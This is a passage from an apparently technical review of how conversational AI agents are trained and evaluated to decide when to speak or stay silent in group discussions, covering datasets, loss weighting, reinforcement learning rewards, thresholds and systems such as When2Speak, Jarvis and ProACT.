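Suppose a developer turns the island chat into training examples. After Owen asks Ruth about the cottage, the right output for Pip is the silence token. After Dana asks about the last ferry, the right output is a message giving the time. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the right token. In *DiscussLLM*, Patel, Melvin and colleagues (2025) computed the loss only on silence tokens and the agent's own messages, so the model was not trained to write the other participants' lines.

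Training is difficult because silence is so often the right choice. If 86 of every 100 examples are silent, a model can reach a fairly low loss by giving silence a probability of 0.86 every time, without learning anything about conversation. If the software then always picks the most likely token, the model will never speak.

The role-play models in *Multi-Party Chat* had this problem. They learned from MultiLIGHT, a set of 10,917 conversations between crowdworkers playing characters in a fantasy game. As the researchers discarded more of the silent examples, the models went from always silent to never silent. Models that named the next speaker, instead of choosing between silence and a message, did better. The best was right 54.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. People who chatted with the agents noticed better-written messages, but not whether a trained model or a random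 draw had chosen the speaker. The researchers suspected that who speaks next hardly matters in open-ended role-play.

Models that watch live video have the same problem, because most frames contain nothing worth reporting. According to the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026), a model trained with uniform weights learns to stay silent. MOSS-VL's training kept all the examples but gave the rarer decision more weight in the loss, so that speaking and silence counted equally in total. *AURA* (2026) and *Beyond Answering* (2026) describe similar corrections. MOSS-VL and *Beyond Answering* also use a "focal" factor, which shrinks the loss on decisions the model already gets right with confidence. In MOSS-VL the factor is $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the right token. When $p$ is 0.9, the decision keeps only 1% of its ordinary loss, so difficult decisions dominate the total.

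### One model or two

Patel and colleagues wanted an agent that joins a discussion only when it has something to add. They defined five types of intervention: correcting a factual error, defining a concept, supplying data, pointing to a source, and drawing together or reframing what people have said. They then used Llama 3 8B to generate group discussions based on questions from Yahoo! Answers. In each one, a participant says something that gives the agent a reason to speak, and the agent speaks exactly once.

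The researchers compared two designs. In the first, a single Llama 3 8B model outputs either the silence token or a message. In the second, a much smaller model, RoBERTa, classifies each turn as "speak" or "silent", and a Llama model writes a message only if the turn is classified as "speak".

| System | Right on turns calling for silence | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prompted only | 81.72% | 30.12 ms |
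| Llama 3 8B, trained to do both jobs | 96.59% | 30.12 ms |
| Separate RoBERTa classifier | 93.18% | 5.90 ms |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the classifier is more efficient but the single model times its interventions better. The efficiency claim is well supported. The classifier took a fifth of the time and 0.47 GB of memory instead of 15.47 GB, although a complete system also needs memory for the model that writes the messages. The timing claim doesn't follow, because the accuracy figure covers only turns that call for silence, so an agent that never spoke would score 100%. The single model's false interruption rate was 3.4% and the classifier's was 6.8%, but without their missed intervention rates we can't tell which one timed its interventions better.

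A design can also give the second model a veto. Chen, Batchelder and colleagues (2025), in *LLAMAPIE*, describe an assistant that whispers one to three words into the wearer's ear during a conversation. A 1-billion-parameter model decides when to call an 8-billion-parameter one, which may still decline by ending its output immediately. To teach it to decline, the researchers mixed in examples where no help was needed. They then varied the proportion and ran each version on the same 100 recorded interviews:

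| Share of "no help needed" examples in training | Calls from the small model | Replies from the large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 180 | 180 |
| 25% | 222 | 101 |
| 50% | 283 | 28 |

The large model answered every call in the first case, 45% in the second and 10% in the third. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the second version's replies highest, at 3.68 out of 5, but the other two were close (3.59 and 3.43). So the mix of examples affected how often the assistant spoke much more than how good its replies were.

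### Fine-tuning on who spoke next

Bhagtani and colleagues also trained the six open models from their zero-shot test, using the same three collections and the same kind of answer key. They drew each training batch equally from their four categories so that common situations would not dominate rare ones. They used LoRA, which leaves the original model fixed and trains a small set of added weights.

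On the AMI meetings, Mistral 7B improved most. Its balanced accuracy there rose from 48.93%, about chance, to 72.28%.

| Mistral 7B on AMI meetings, % right | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly addressed | 89 | 81 |
| Expected to respond, though nobody named them | 83 | 59 |
| Not referenced | 15 | 86 |
| Mentioned but not addressed | 8 | 62 |

These scores imply that the model's false interruption rate fell from 87% to 20%, while its missed intervention rate rose from 15% to 35%. Before training, the model spoke at nearly every opportunity, so it missed few interventions. After training, it was much better at distinguishing turns where it should speak from turns where it should stay silent, but it still stayed silent on two in five of the turns where a participant should have spoken without being named.

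Leaving aside gpt-oss-20b, every model got worse at these turns in the meetings and in *Friends*, where Qwen3-8B dropped from 87% to 48%. Four of the five improved on them in the earnings calls. An assistant's proactive contributions would be turns of this kind, so the average understates how much the loss matters for an agent like Pip.

Training did little for gpt-oss-20b. Its published balanced accuracy rose by four points on the meetings and by less than one point on the other collections. Even those gains are doubtful, because balanced accuracy calculated from its scores in the four categories stays at about 54% on the meetings and falls from about 50% to 44% on the earnings calls. Bhagtani and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the model's built-in tendency to reason at length conflicted with the short answers it was being trained to give.

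The researchers tested whether giving reasons helps. A teacher model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each training example with its right answer and wrote one sentence justifying that answer. Qwen2.5 7B then learned to write such a sentence before its decision. The researchers tried this only with that model on *Friends*, so the results for Mistral and the others come from training on decisions alone. With reasons, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.8%, but balanced accuracy rose only from 66.6% to 68.5%. Together, these figures imply that the false interruption rate fell from 48% to 20% and the missed intervention rate rose from 19% to 43%. Learning to give reasons mostly made the model quieter, which raised its accuracy because 60% of the *Friends* test turns call for silence.

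The teacher's reasons are flawed because it had to defend the recorded answer even when that answer was questionable, as it was after Chandler shouted at Joey. Training on a fluent reason for a bad label may teach the model the mistake more thoroughly than training on the label alone.

More varied data helped more clearly. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on all three collections at once, its balanced accuracy was 70% to 74% on each, two to five points higher than when they trained it on each collection separately.

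### When2Speak and its four stages

None of those transcripts includes an AI assistant. Nama and colleagues built When2Speak to fill that gap, borrowing the five intervention types and much of the method from Patel and colleagues. They made the data in four stages:

1. **Source questions.** They cleaned a public collection from Yahoo! Answers and kept 16,000 questions, each with its details and best answer.
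2. **Scenario.** For each question, GPT-4o-mini invented a group of people who might discuss it and picked the most fitting of the five types.
3. **Transcript.** GPT-4 Turbo wrote a discussion of at least 20 exchanges between two to six people and an agent. A random draw set the style (six options, such as debate or storytelling), the tone (five options) and how people react to the agent (four options, including ignoring it). After each human message, the model wrote either a contribution from the agent or a greater-than sign, which stands for silence.
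4. **Examples.** A window of eight messages slides along each transcript, and the label is what the agent did next.

The resulting dataset has 216,799 examples, including 173,325 for training. All examples from a conversation stay in the same split, so no model is tested on a discussion it has partly seen in training. Synthesis is the most common type of intervention (36%) and concept definition the least common (9%).

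The dataset has two versions. In one, a single "speak" token replaces the agent's message, so the model only decides whether to speak. In the other, the model must write the message itself. The main results use the first version and are measured in macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for speaking and for silence. An agent that never speaks scores 0.466.

| Model | Macro F1, zero-shot | Macro F1, fine-tuned | False interruption rate, zero-shot | False interruption rate, fine-tuned |
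|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.569 | 0.697 | 0.257 | 0.163 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.499 | 0.729 | 0.435 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.206 | 0.737 | 0.897 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.466 | 0.739 | 0.000 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.337 | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.044 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.325 | 0.747 | 0.749 | 0.050 |

Every model in the table improved, and size made little difference above 4 billion parameters. Two smaller Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, ended up always staying silent. The larger open models still missed about half of the turns that called for speech (missed intervention rates of 0.488 to 0.549). They did better when someone had addressed the agent. For the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, macro F1 was 0.850 on those turns and 0.707 when nobody had invited the agent to speak.

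Models that also had to write the message were quieter still. Llama-3.1-8B's missed intervention rate rose from 0.521 to 0.768, and its false interruption rate fell to 0.007. One likely cause is that the software picks the single most probable token. Suppose the model assigns a 70% probability to speaking and 30% to silence. With a single "speak" token, it speaks. If it has to start a real message, the 70% is split among "Actually", "I", "The" and many other openings. None of these may reach 30%, in which case the model stays silent. The same effect could partly explain the single model's low false interruption rate in *DiscussLLM*. A developer can avoid it by comparing the silence token's probability with the combined probability of all other tokens.

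### Reinforcement learning and its reward

To make the model less timid, Nama and colleagues continued training the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning. For each example the model produces eight outputs, and a reward function scores them. Outputs that score above the average of the eight become more likely, and those below it less likely. If $R_i$ is the reward for output $i$, the size of the push is

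$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

The reward is the sum of four terms:

| Term | Value | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +1 if right, −1 if wrong | Every turn |
| Timing | +0.1 for speaking at most two turns early, falling to −0.1 for much too early | Turns calling for speech |
| Type | +0.3 if GPT-4o-mini judges that the type of intervention matches the label | Correct contributions |
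| Necessity | $-\lambda$, with $\lambda$ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 | False interruptions |

With $\lambda = 0.5$, averaged over three runs, the missed intervention rate fell from 0.521 to 0.186 and the false interruption rate rose from 0.044 to 0.227. Macro F1 fell from 0.740 to 0.673. The paper's text gives a smaller drop of 0.036, from a single run. The F1 score doesn't show which model a group would prefer, because it doesn't measure how much each mistake matters.

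Suppose a group chat has 1,000 turns, of which 125 call for the agent to speak, roughly the proportion in the test data.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Interruptions | Misses | Share of its messages that are wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 640 | 16 | 15% |
| Fine-tuned | 39 | 65 | 61% |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 199 | 23 | 34% |

Reinforcement learning avoids about 42 misses at the price of 160 more interruptions. That is a good bargain only if a miss does more harm than $160/42 \approx 3.8$ interruptions. The same arithmetic gives the best choice at any relative cost:

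| Harm of a miss, in interruptions | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.64 | Never speak |
| 0.64 to 3.8 | Fine-tuned model |
| 3.8 to 29 | Model with reinforcement learning |
| Above 29 | Speak on every turn |

If an interruption is penalized three times as heavily as a miss, as assumed earlier, the group would be better off with an agent that never spoke. Nama and colleagues have the opposite case in mind, in which a facilitator's silence would let a discussion go wrong. The more talkative model could be worth having there.

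The break-even point also depends on how often the agent is needed. If only 20 turns in 1,000 call for speech, a miss has to be as bad as 27 interruptions before the second model is better. An ordinary group of friends may well need its assistant this rarely.

### The reward or the batches?

Nama and colleagues attribute the fall in misses to a reward that weights misses and interruptions differently. But the necessity term increases the penalty for interruptions, which should have made the model quieter, and it became much more talkative.

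Their own tests point to another cause. They trained one model with the accuracy term alone, which treats both errors the same, and then added the other terms one at a time:

| Training | False interruption rate | Missed intervention rate | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.044 | 0.521 | 1.65 |
| Accuracy term | 0.213 | 0.201 | 1.63 |
| Timing term added | 0.204 | 0.201 | 1.67 |
| Type term added | 0.165 | 0.262 | 1.61 |
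| Necessity term added (full reward) | 0.170 | 0.246 | 1.64 |
| Full reward, average of three runs | 0.227 | 0.186 | 1.64 |

The symmetric reward alone produced the whole shift. In these single runs, the extra terms, if anything, moved the model back towards silence. Changing $\lambda$ made little difference either. The false interruption rate was 0.195 at the lowest $\lambda$ and 0.214 at the highest, although a heavier penalty should have reduced it.

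The mix of examples also changed. Fine-tuning had used the natural mix, but for reinforcement learning Nama and colleagues built batches in which half the examples called for speech and half for silence. They did this because random batches of 32 contained about 28 turns that called for silence and 4 that called for speech, and a model trained on those soon stopped speaking altogether. Once all eight outputs for an example are silent, they usually score the same, and the model learns nothing from that example.

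Changing a batch from 28 silent and 4 speaking turns to 16 of each makes each speaking turn count seven times as much, relative to a silent one, as it does in the real mix. A model that maximizes a symmetric reward on such batches will therefore behave as if a miss were seven times as bad as an interruption. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) describes the same effect in simpler classifiers. If the natural ratio of rare to common cases is 1 to 5 and the training data are balanced, the classifier should answer "rare" only when rare cases outnumber common ones five to one. Across 26 datasets, this correction reduced errors by 10.6% on average.

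The ratio of the penalties for a miss and an interruption also sets a threshold for speaking, by the rule derived earlier from Horvitz. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the same rule for classifiers in general. With equal penalties, the model should speak when the chance that it is wanted exceeds 50%. Balancing the batches made a miss count seven times as much as an interruption, which lowered the threshold to about 12.5%. The full reward with $\lambda = 0.5$ raises the threshold only slightly, because an interruption then scores 2.5 points less than the right choice and a miss scores 2 to 2.4 points less.

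Did reinforcement learning also make the model better at telling the two kinds of turn apart? The last column of the table suggests not. It uses a measure from signal detection theory,

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(1-\text{missed intervention rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false interruption rate}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and under the measure's assumptions a model that merely becomes more willing to speak keeps the same $d'$. Calculated from the published rates, it is 1.65 after fine-tuning and 1.64 after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning itself had raised it from 0.52. So fine-tuning taught the model to recognise the right turns, and reinforcement learning seems only to have changed how sure it must be before speaking.

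The calculation assumes that the model's evidence follows bell curves of equal width for both kinds of turn, so it isn't proof. Two experiments would settle the matter. One is to fine-tune on balanced batches without reinforcement learning, as Bhagtani and colleagues did with their own data. The other is to let the fine-tuned model speak whenever the probability of the "speak" token exceeds a threshold below one half. If some threshold gives the same pair of error rates as reinforcement learning, then changing the threshold would have been enough.

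In their appendix, Nama and colleagues attribute part of the rise in interruptions to the balanced batches, and they recommend adjusting the threshold next. No version trained with reinforcement learning met their target of a false interruption rate of 0.10 or less. But the same shift that added interruptions also reduced misses, so the balanced batches also explain part of that improvement.

A threshold also lets one trained model serve any set of costs, as *Misaligned by Design* (2025) notes in comparing it with reweighting and resampling, two other ways to handle unequal costs. A developer who builds the costs into training has to retrain the model when they change. Groups differ in how much they mind interruptions, so a setting that each group can change is more useful than one ratio fixed for everybody.

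### What synthetic conversations can teach

The scores on When2Speak and *DiscussLLM* come from test conversations written by the same process as the training conversations. In both datasets, the language model writing the conversation was told from the start that an agent would appear and was instructed to write a clear trigger for it. In one printed example from *DiscussLLM*, a participant says the American emergency number is 911 because of the *Titanic*, another agrees that this is a great story, and the agent corrects them. A model trained on thousands of such scenes learns where another language model would bring the agent in. This overlaps with what a real group wants, but the conversations contain no real people's preferences.

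Synthetic groups are also too orderly. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the beginnings of real meetings and debates and had them write the next 30 turns. A judge model then rated these continuations and the real ones. Out of 10, the real continuations scored 5.2 for consistency and 5.7 for collaboration, while those GPT-4.1 wrote all at once scored 9.5 and 9.7. GPT-4.1's continuations had almost no misunderstandings, interruptions, evasive answers or digressions.

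Kamoi and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to include confused or obstructive behaviour about as often as people do. When the model wrote 30 turns at once, its scores hardly moved (9.3 and 9.4). When it wrote one turn at a time, they fell to 1.3 because almost every participant was confused or obstructive. Training GPT-4.1 on real conversations brought the overall scores close to human ones, but the participants kept repeating themselves.

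GPT-4 Turbo wrote each When2Speak discussion in one go. One of the six styles asks for "casual, overlapping dialogue and interruptions", but the results from Kamoi and colleagues suggest that this request may have had little effect, though they did not test GPT-4 Turbo and used formal meetings and debates rather than chats. Messy dialogue matters for learning silence because it contains many moments when an agent could step in but shouldn't. The instructions also banned punctuation, so the models learned to spot openings without seeing question marks.

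Readers often don't notice that anything is missing. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed people real Reddit conversations beside ones written by language models. People mistook the artificial conversation for the human one 39% of the time. When Llama 3 70B had written it, they identified it correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is consistent with Kamoi and colleagues, because a single polite, well-organised discussion is believable, and the problem appears only when nearly all discussions are like that.

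Synthetic labels are also too exact. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that people who had taken part in a chat usually accepted a given contribution anywhere within a stretch of several turns. When2Speak, however, labels particular turns as the right ones. An agent that speaks one turn late is therefore marked wrong twice, for a miss and an interruption, even though the group might not have minded.

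Still, synthetic data can teach a model to use the silence token reliably and to stop answering every message, which accounts for most of the improvement over zero-shot models. It also supplies scenes with an AI agent in them, which recordings of people don't have. How well the timing carries over to real conversation is much less certain, and Nama and colleagues report no test on real group chats.

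Chen and colleagues trained their earpiece assistant entirely on dialogues written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then tested it on real conversations. On synthetic test dialogues, it spoke on 14% to 15% of turns. On recordings of mock job interviews, it spoke on 6% to 8%, depending on which published count is used. The researchers take this as a sign that the assistant adapts well, since the people in the interviews weren't expecting help. It could equally have failed to recognise openings in speech unlike its training data. Nobody had marked when help would have been welcome in the interviews, so the test cannot distinguish good restraint from missed chances.

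## Recognising when a group needs an unrequested contribution

Nobody has asked for a proactive contribution, so an agent can't find the moment for one by working out who is talking to it. It has to notice that the conversation has gone wrong or lacks something. Recent systems look for four kinds of reason to speak, all of which could come up in the island chat:

| Reason to speak | Example | What could confirm it |
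|---|---|---|
| A factual error | Owen plans to catch a nine o'clock boat that doesn't exist | The ferry timetable |
| A missing fact | Nobody remembers when the key office closes | The booking confirmation |
| A stalled or conflicted discussion | Owen and Ruth argue about the car for the third time | Somebody's opinion of the discussion |
| An absent person's view | Dana is offline, but told Pip that she can't leave before noon | What Dana told Pip, or says later |

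Pip and anyone testing Pip need a way to confirm that the reason for speaking is real. Both can use a timetable for this. The argument about the car is harder to judge, because the friends may be about to reach a decision and may disagree about whether they wanted help.

### Self-repair as a reason to wait

Even a definite error isn't always a reason to speak. If Ruth is already typing that there is no nine o'clock boat, a correction from Pip only repeats hers, and Owen is corrected twice in front of his friends. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks argued in 1977 that people prefer self-repair, in which speakers correct their own mistakes. An agent in a group can treat a correction by any of the participants as self-repair, since the agent is the outsider.

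*Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) builds this preference into a voice agent that joins Zoom meetings. The agent reads a document beforehand, such as a contract or a research paper. It speaks up when the group misstates or can't recall something in the document and doesn't resolve the problem within a few turns.

### From a flagged turn to a spoken correction

Software first splits the document into numbered sentences. After each turn, apart from backchannels such as "yeah", a language model called the monitor gives the turn one of six statuses:

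| Status | Meaning | Possible reason to speak? |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect fact | Someone asserts something the document contradicts | Yes |
| Missing fact | The group needs a fact that the document contains | Yes |
| Misattribution | Someone credits the document with a claim it doesn't support | Yes |
| On track | The talk agrees with the document | No |
| Off topic | Logistics or side chat | No |
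| Unanswerable | The document covers the topic but lacks the detail the group needs | No |

The monitor also names the point at issue in a short phrase, such as "the dataset size used for training", so that the system can recognise the same problem when people raise it again in different words. If there is a possible reason to speak, it lists up to three document sentences that settle the point.

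A self-repair check runs at the same time. A language model reviews the open problems and proposes closing any that the participants have resolved. Fixed rules then check that the correct value came up in the last three turns, with any numbers matching exactly. A question or "I can't recall" doesn't count. Oh and colleagues give "two dozen" as an answer that the model would recognise and simple word matching would miss. Taken literally, though, their exact-match rule would reject "two dozen" if the document has "24".

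A ledger keeps the open problems. Each has a count, which starts at one and rises whenever the monitor reports the same problem again. A turn about something else leaves the count alone, while a turn in which the group gets the point right sets it back to zero. The gate lets Jarvis speak only if all of these hold:

- The count has reached two.
- The self-repair check hasn't closed the problem.
- Neither Jarvis nor the group has dealt with the point in the last six turns.
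- Jarvis hasn't just given the same answer.

A model writes the reply only after that, citing document sentences by number. Software looks up the numbers, and if none matches a real sentence, Jarvis stays silent. Otherwise, Jarvis gives the answer and the page. The lookup guarantees that the cited sentence exists, but not that the reply reports it correctly.

### One wrong figure, corrected and left standing

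One of the test conversations is about a paper that counts 203 accessibility reviews for the Amazon Kindle app. The first speaker gives the number as 207. Under the rules, the monitor should report an incorrect fact and the ledger should open a problem with a count of one, which is too low to pass the gate. The second speaker wants to think about what this means for the study and doesn't repeat the number, so the count stays at one. Then the first speaker admits misremembering and corrects the figure to 203. The self-repair check finds the right number, the ledger closes the problem, and Jarvis never speaks.

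In another conversation, nobody corrects the mistake until Jarvis does. A paper suggests that designers consider whether people might discover or use household technology in 200 years, but the first speaker gives the figure as 150. The second remarks that the study reads differently with 150, and the first proposes carrying that figure forward. Jarvis then gives the figure as 200 and points to page 7. All three turns contain the error, and Jarvis needs only two detections to speak, so the monitor probably missed the error in one of the first two turns, or described it so differently in each that the ledger didn't match them.

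These conversations differ before the correction arrives, because the second speaker repeats the wrong figure in only one of them. Oh and colleagues planted the errors to follow this pattern throughout. Jarvis may therefore have waited in the Kindle case only because nobody repeated "207". In a real meeting, a colleague might well repeat the number before someone else corrects it, which would raise the count to two and prompt Jarvis to speak too early.

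### 4,320 planted events

Oh and colleagues generated discussions of 180 papers from CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. For each paper, two simulated researchers talk for 280 turns, with 24 planted events. Jarvis should speak in response to 14 of these events, an average of once every 20 turns.

| Planted event | Number | Right action | What Jarvis did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question the paper answers but the speakers don't | 1,800 | Answer | Spoke on 91% |
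| Error that nobody corrects | 720 | Correct it | Spoke on 77% |
| Error that the speakers correct | 720 | Stay silent | Silent after the correction on 97% |
| Question that the other speaker answers | 720 | Stay silent | Silent on 97% |
| Question the paper doesn't answer | 360 | Invent nothing | Invented an answer on 2.5% |

The system's log shows whether Jarvis spoke. Claude Sonnet 5 used the paper and the right answer to judge what Jarvis said, and on a sample of 100, more than 95% of its verdicts matched those of two human annotators. When Jarvis spoke about an unanswered question or an uncorrected error, it was at least partly right 95% to 97% of the time.

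The matched pairs measure whether an agent holds back when the group doesn't need it. Both conversations in a pair start with the same kind of false claim and differ only in whether the speakers then correct it, so an agent that always speaks or never speaks can't do well on both. In stretches with no error and no open question, Jarvis spoke only 51 times in 10,800 turns.

Waiting made a large difference. When Oh and colleagues removed both the second detection and the self-repair check, Jarvis stayed silent on only 16% of the errors that the speakers corrected. It interrupted before the correction on 80% of those errors, or about 576.

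But waiting also caused Jarvis to miss some errors. It missed 166 of the 720 uncorrected errors, 44 of them because the gate waited for a second detection and Jarvis never returned to the problem. In another 64 cases, the monitor detected no error. Most of the misses (117 of 166) were facts that a speaker had imported from another paper. To catch one of these, Jarvis has to determine that the fact appears nowhere in a long document, whereas a changed number contradicts a particular sentence.

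By these figures, waiting prevented up to 13 interruptions for every correction lost. The ratio is so favourable partly because the researchers had the speakers correct exactly half of the errors.

### Errors in live meetings

Oh and colleagues also ran 14 live Zoom sessions about one of two papers. A member of the research team led every session and slipped in false statements from a prepared sheet. The 23 participants had read the paper and knew that there would be errors, but not which ones or when. (Nine groups of three and five pairs add up to 23 participants only if the researcher filled one place in each, so five sessions had a single participant.)

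Jarvis decided to intervene 164 times, and 85% of these decisions came within two turns of the problem. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the interventions and the researchers checked each score. They judged 148 correct, 15 partly correct and one wrong, which Jarvis never got to deliver.

| Problem | Number | Jarvis acted | A person fixed it first | Nobody fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | 84 | 52 | 10 | 22 |
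| Participant's own error | 32 | 19 | 4 | 9 |
| Question or missing fact | 107 | 84 | 5 | 18 |

The participants' own errors are the most informative because nobody worded them to suit the monitor. Jarvis acted on 59% of these and 62% of the planted errors, both well below the 77% in the synthetic test. The 59% figure is rough because there were only 32 spontaneous errors.

People fixed 14 of the 116 errors (12%) before Jarvis did. If that rate is typical, the case for waiting is weaker than in the synthetic test. At the synthetic test's rates, waiting would avoid about ten interruptions per 100 errors but lose about five corrections. That would still be worthwhile if an interruption does three times as much harm as a useful correction does good. The true rate of self-repair is probably higher than 12%, though, because the researcher had no reason to correct a planted error and Jarvis often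 spoke before anyone else had much time to.

In the last two parts of each session, the researchers changed the required count to one and then to three. Jarvis intervened 40 times when the count was one and 20 times when it was three, but the participants' ratings showed no clear preference for either setting.

### Raising a hand or speaking up

Jarvis can enter a conversation in two ways. In one mode, it waits for two seconds of silence and then talks, stopping if someone talks over it for half a second. If it had spoken for less than two seconds, it later starts again from the beginning. If it had spoken for two to five seconds, it later returns to the interrupted sentence, and after more than five it drops the rest. In a test with 54 interruptions, it stopped in 51, typically after about half a second. In the other mode, Jarvis raises its hand in Zoom and speaks only if someone tells it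 to go ahead within a minute.

Ten participants preferred the raised hand, five preferred Jarvis to speak directly, and eight said it depended. On a five-point scale where higher meant less intrusive, the average rating rose from 3.57 for speaking directly to 4.70 for the raised hand. Everyone experienced direct speech first, so some of the rise may reflect growing used to Jarvis. The researcher gave Jarvis permission to speak, so participants didn't have to watch for the raised hand or decide when to call on it.

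The median wait for permission was 6.5 seconds, but the slowest tenth of waits lasted over 50 seconds, and nine requests lapsed. In ten cases, a person stated the fact before Jarvis could, nearly always in the parts of the session that used hand-raising, and sometimes after reading the pending answer on the screen. Oh and colleagues count the repetition that followed as a drawback of the delay. A person stating the fact first could equally be a success for self-repair, provided that Jarvis then lowers its hand instead of repeating the fact.

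A raised hand may also spare people some embarrassment. One participant found it "a little embarrassing" to have Jarvis correct them "over and over". Oh and colleagues suggest that a correction feels less imposed if the group has invited it. Participants agreed much more about evidence, and 21 of 23 wanted to see the cited passage on screen. They could most easily imagine using Jarvis in routine work meetings and were most wary of it in presentations, interviews and private conversations.

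### Breakdowns without an answer key

A group can also get stuck when nobody has a fact wrong. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProACT*, define eight breakdowns in collaboration:

- a conflict between goals or preferences
- uncertainty about what the group needs or has to decide
- a plan that lacks an owner, a deadline or a next step
- a forgotten constraint, such as a budget limit
- drift away from the goal
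- a discussion that goes in circles
- one person dominating, or an important voice missing
- a risky commitment

After each message, the ProACT agent looks for one of these breakdowns. It stays silent if it finds none, or if people are already dealing with the problem. Otherwise it follows a short set of instructions for that breakdown. If a discussion is going in circles, the instructions are to name the trade-off that keeps coming back and suggest a simple way to decide.

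Yang and colleagues tested five models at 3,244 points in conversations. Most points came from GitHub discussions of software and from meeting transcripts, and 800 were synthetic. Several language models labelled each point as calling for silence or intervention, and two doctoral students reviewed the doubtful ones. Half the points in the final set called for silence. The study compared ProACT with Direct Chat, in which the same model writes the next assistant message. GPT-5.4-Nano, a small OpenAI model, judged the results and scored ProACT higher on every measure for all five models. With Kimi K2.5, the share of appropriate actions was 22% under Direct Chat and 87% under ProACT.

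Direct Chat is a weak baseline. With GPT-5.4, it replied at every point labelled for silence, while ProACT replied at 39.3% of them. Comparing ProACT with a single prompt that allows silence would better test whether the eight categories help.

The judge's decisions also differ from the labels on when an agent should speak. At points labelled for silence, the judge approved 65% of Direct Chat's replies. It approved 89.6% of ProACT's choices to speak or stay silent there, which means it accepted at least 73% of the replies ProACT gave. At points labelled for intervention, the published shares imply that ProACT stayed silent about 28% of the time, and the judge accepted 83.5% of those silences. Measured against the labels, ProACT with GPT-5.4 has a balanced accuracy of about 66%, but the judge found nearly all of its choices appropriate.

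Yang and colleagues treat their labels as a reference rather than the truth, and suggest that many apparent misses are moments when either speaking or staying silent would be acceptable. That seems right, but it makes restraint very hard to measure. When Jarvis speaks after the group has already corrected 207 to 203, the interruption is needless however it is worded, but there is no similar fact to show whether a disagreement has gone on too long.

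### Judging a mediator by what happens next

Researchers can avoid labelling individual turns by measuring how the group fares afterwards. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) did this with six negotiation exercises from a Harvard Law School programme. Claude Sonnet 4 played all the negotiators. A "social" mediator looked for four kinds of trouble: differing perceptions, negative emotions, faulty reasoning and poor communication. It scored how urgently they required intervention and spoke when the score passed a threshold. The researchers compared it with a generic mediator, which used two simple prompts to decide when and how to intervene, and with no mediator.

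GPT-4.1 inferred each negotiator's position from what they said and scored how closely the positions agreed. As a check, people judged which of two excerpts showed more consensus, and they agreed with GPT-4.1 in 91% of cases. The table shows the rise in consensus from the first ten turns to the last ten, averaged over 30 negotiations per cell.

| Negotiators' style | No mediator | Generic mediator | Social mediator |
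|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.74% | 20.13% | 22.59% |
| Avoiding contentious topics | 17.49% | 14.31% | 13.25% |
| No set style | 11.36% | 10.93% | 11.39% |
| Competing | 6.83% | 7.01% | 10.65% |

The social mediator tested by Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues helped accommodating negotiators, who were supposed to be easy, about as much as competing ones. In both groups, consensus rose by about 3.8 points more than it did without a mediator. The mediator did harm only among negotiators who were avoiding contentious topics, where consensus rose by 4.2 points less. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the mediator is most useful in hard negotiations and can disrupt easy ones.

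Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate how intelligently the mediator intervened each time. The ratings had practically no correlation with whether consensus then rose faster (0.01). They offer two explanations. Competing negotiators may reject even good suggestions, and good mediation sometimes exposes a hidden disagreement, which lowers consensus before it can recover. Both are plausible, but if consensus can fall after a good intervention, a fall doesn't show that the mediator should have kept quiet.

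### A facilitator that learned to hold back

Real participants can at least say how the discussion felt. For *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) recruited groups of three for an open discussion, a negotiation over real money and a joint choice of charity. In 432 of these conversations, an AI facilitator followed a hand-written prompt for each task. The researchers then used the transcripts, ratings and outcomes to develop a single set of rules for all three tasks.

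The system learns its rules through repeated comparison. One model draws lessons from a batch of conversations, and another turns them into edits to the rules. A judge model then compares the actions that the old and new rules would produce at the same point in a conversation and picks the better one, without being told which rules produced it. The system keeps rules that helped and removes those that repeatedly did harm. Liu, Kuo and colleagues chose this method because facilitation has no automatic test of success. The judge agreed fairly well with human annotators, with a kappa of 0.70.

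The result was a playbook of 53 rules, with no fixed list of breakdowns. After each message, the facilitator decides whether to speak and cites the rules behind its choice. Several rules concern restraint, such as staying silent during a rapid exchange, holding back after one participant asks another a question, and waiting longer after a controversial claim.

The judge compared the playbook with the hand-written prompts at 736 points in conversations not used for learning. The playbook won 61.4% of the time, counting ties as half. Its win rate was highest, at 66.9%, where the hand-written prompts had led the facilitator to speak. In Liu, Kuo and colleagues' breakdown, rules about holding back account for 134 of the playbook's 274 wins, mostly at points where the facilitator with hand-written prompts had spoken. This suggests that more silence contributed to the higher win rate, though they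 attribute it to better interventions instead.

A further 462 live conversations, with new participants, used the playbook:

| Measure | Hand-written prompts | Learned playbook |
|---|---|---|
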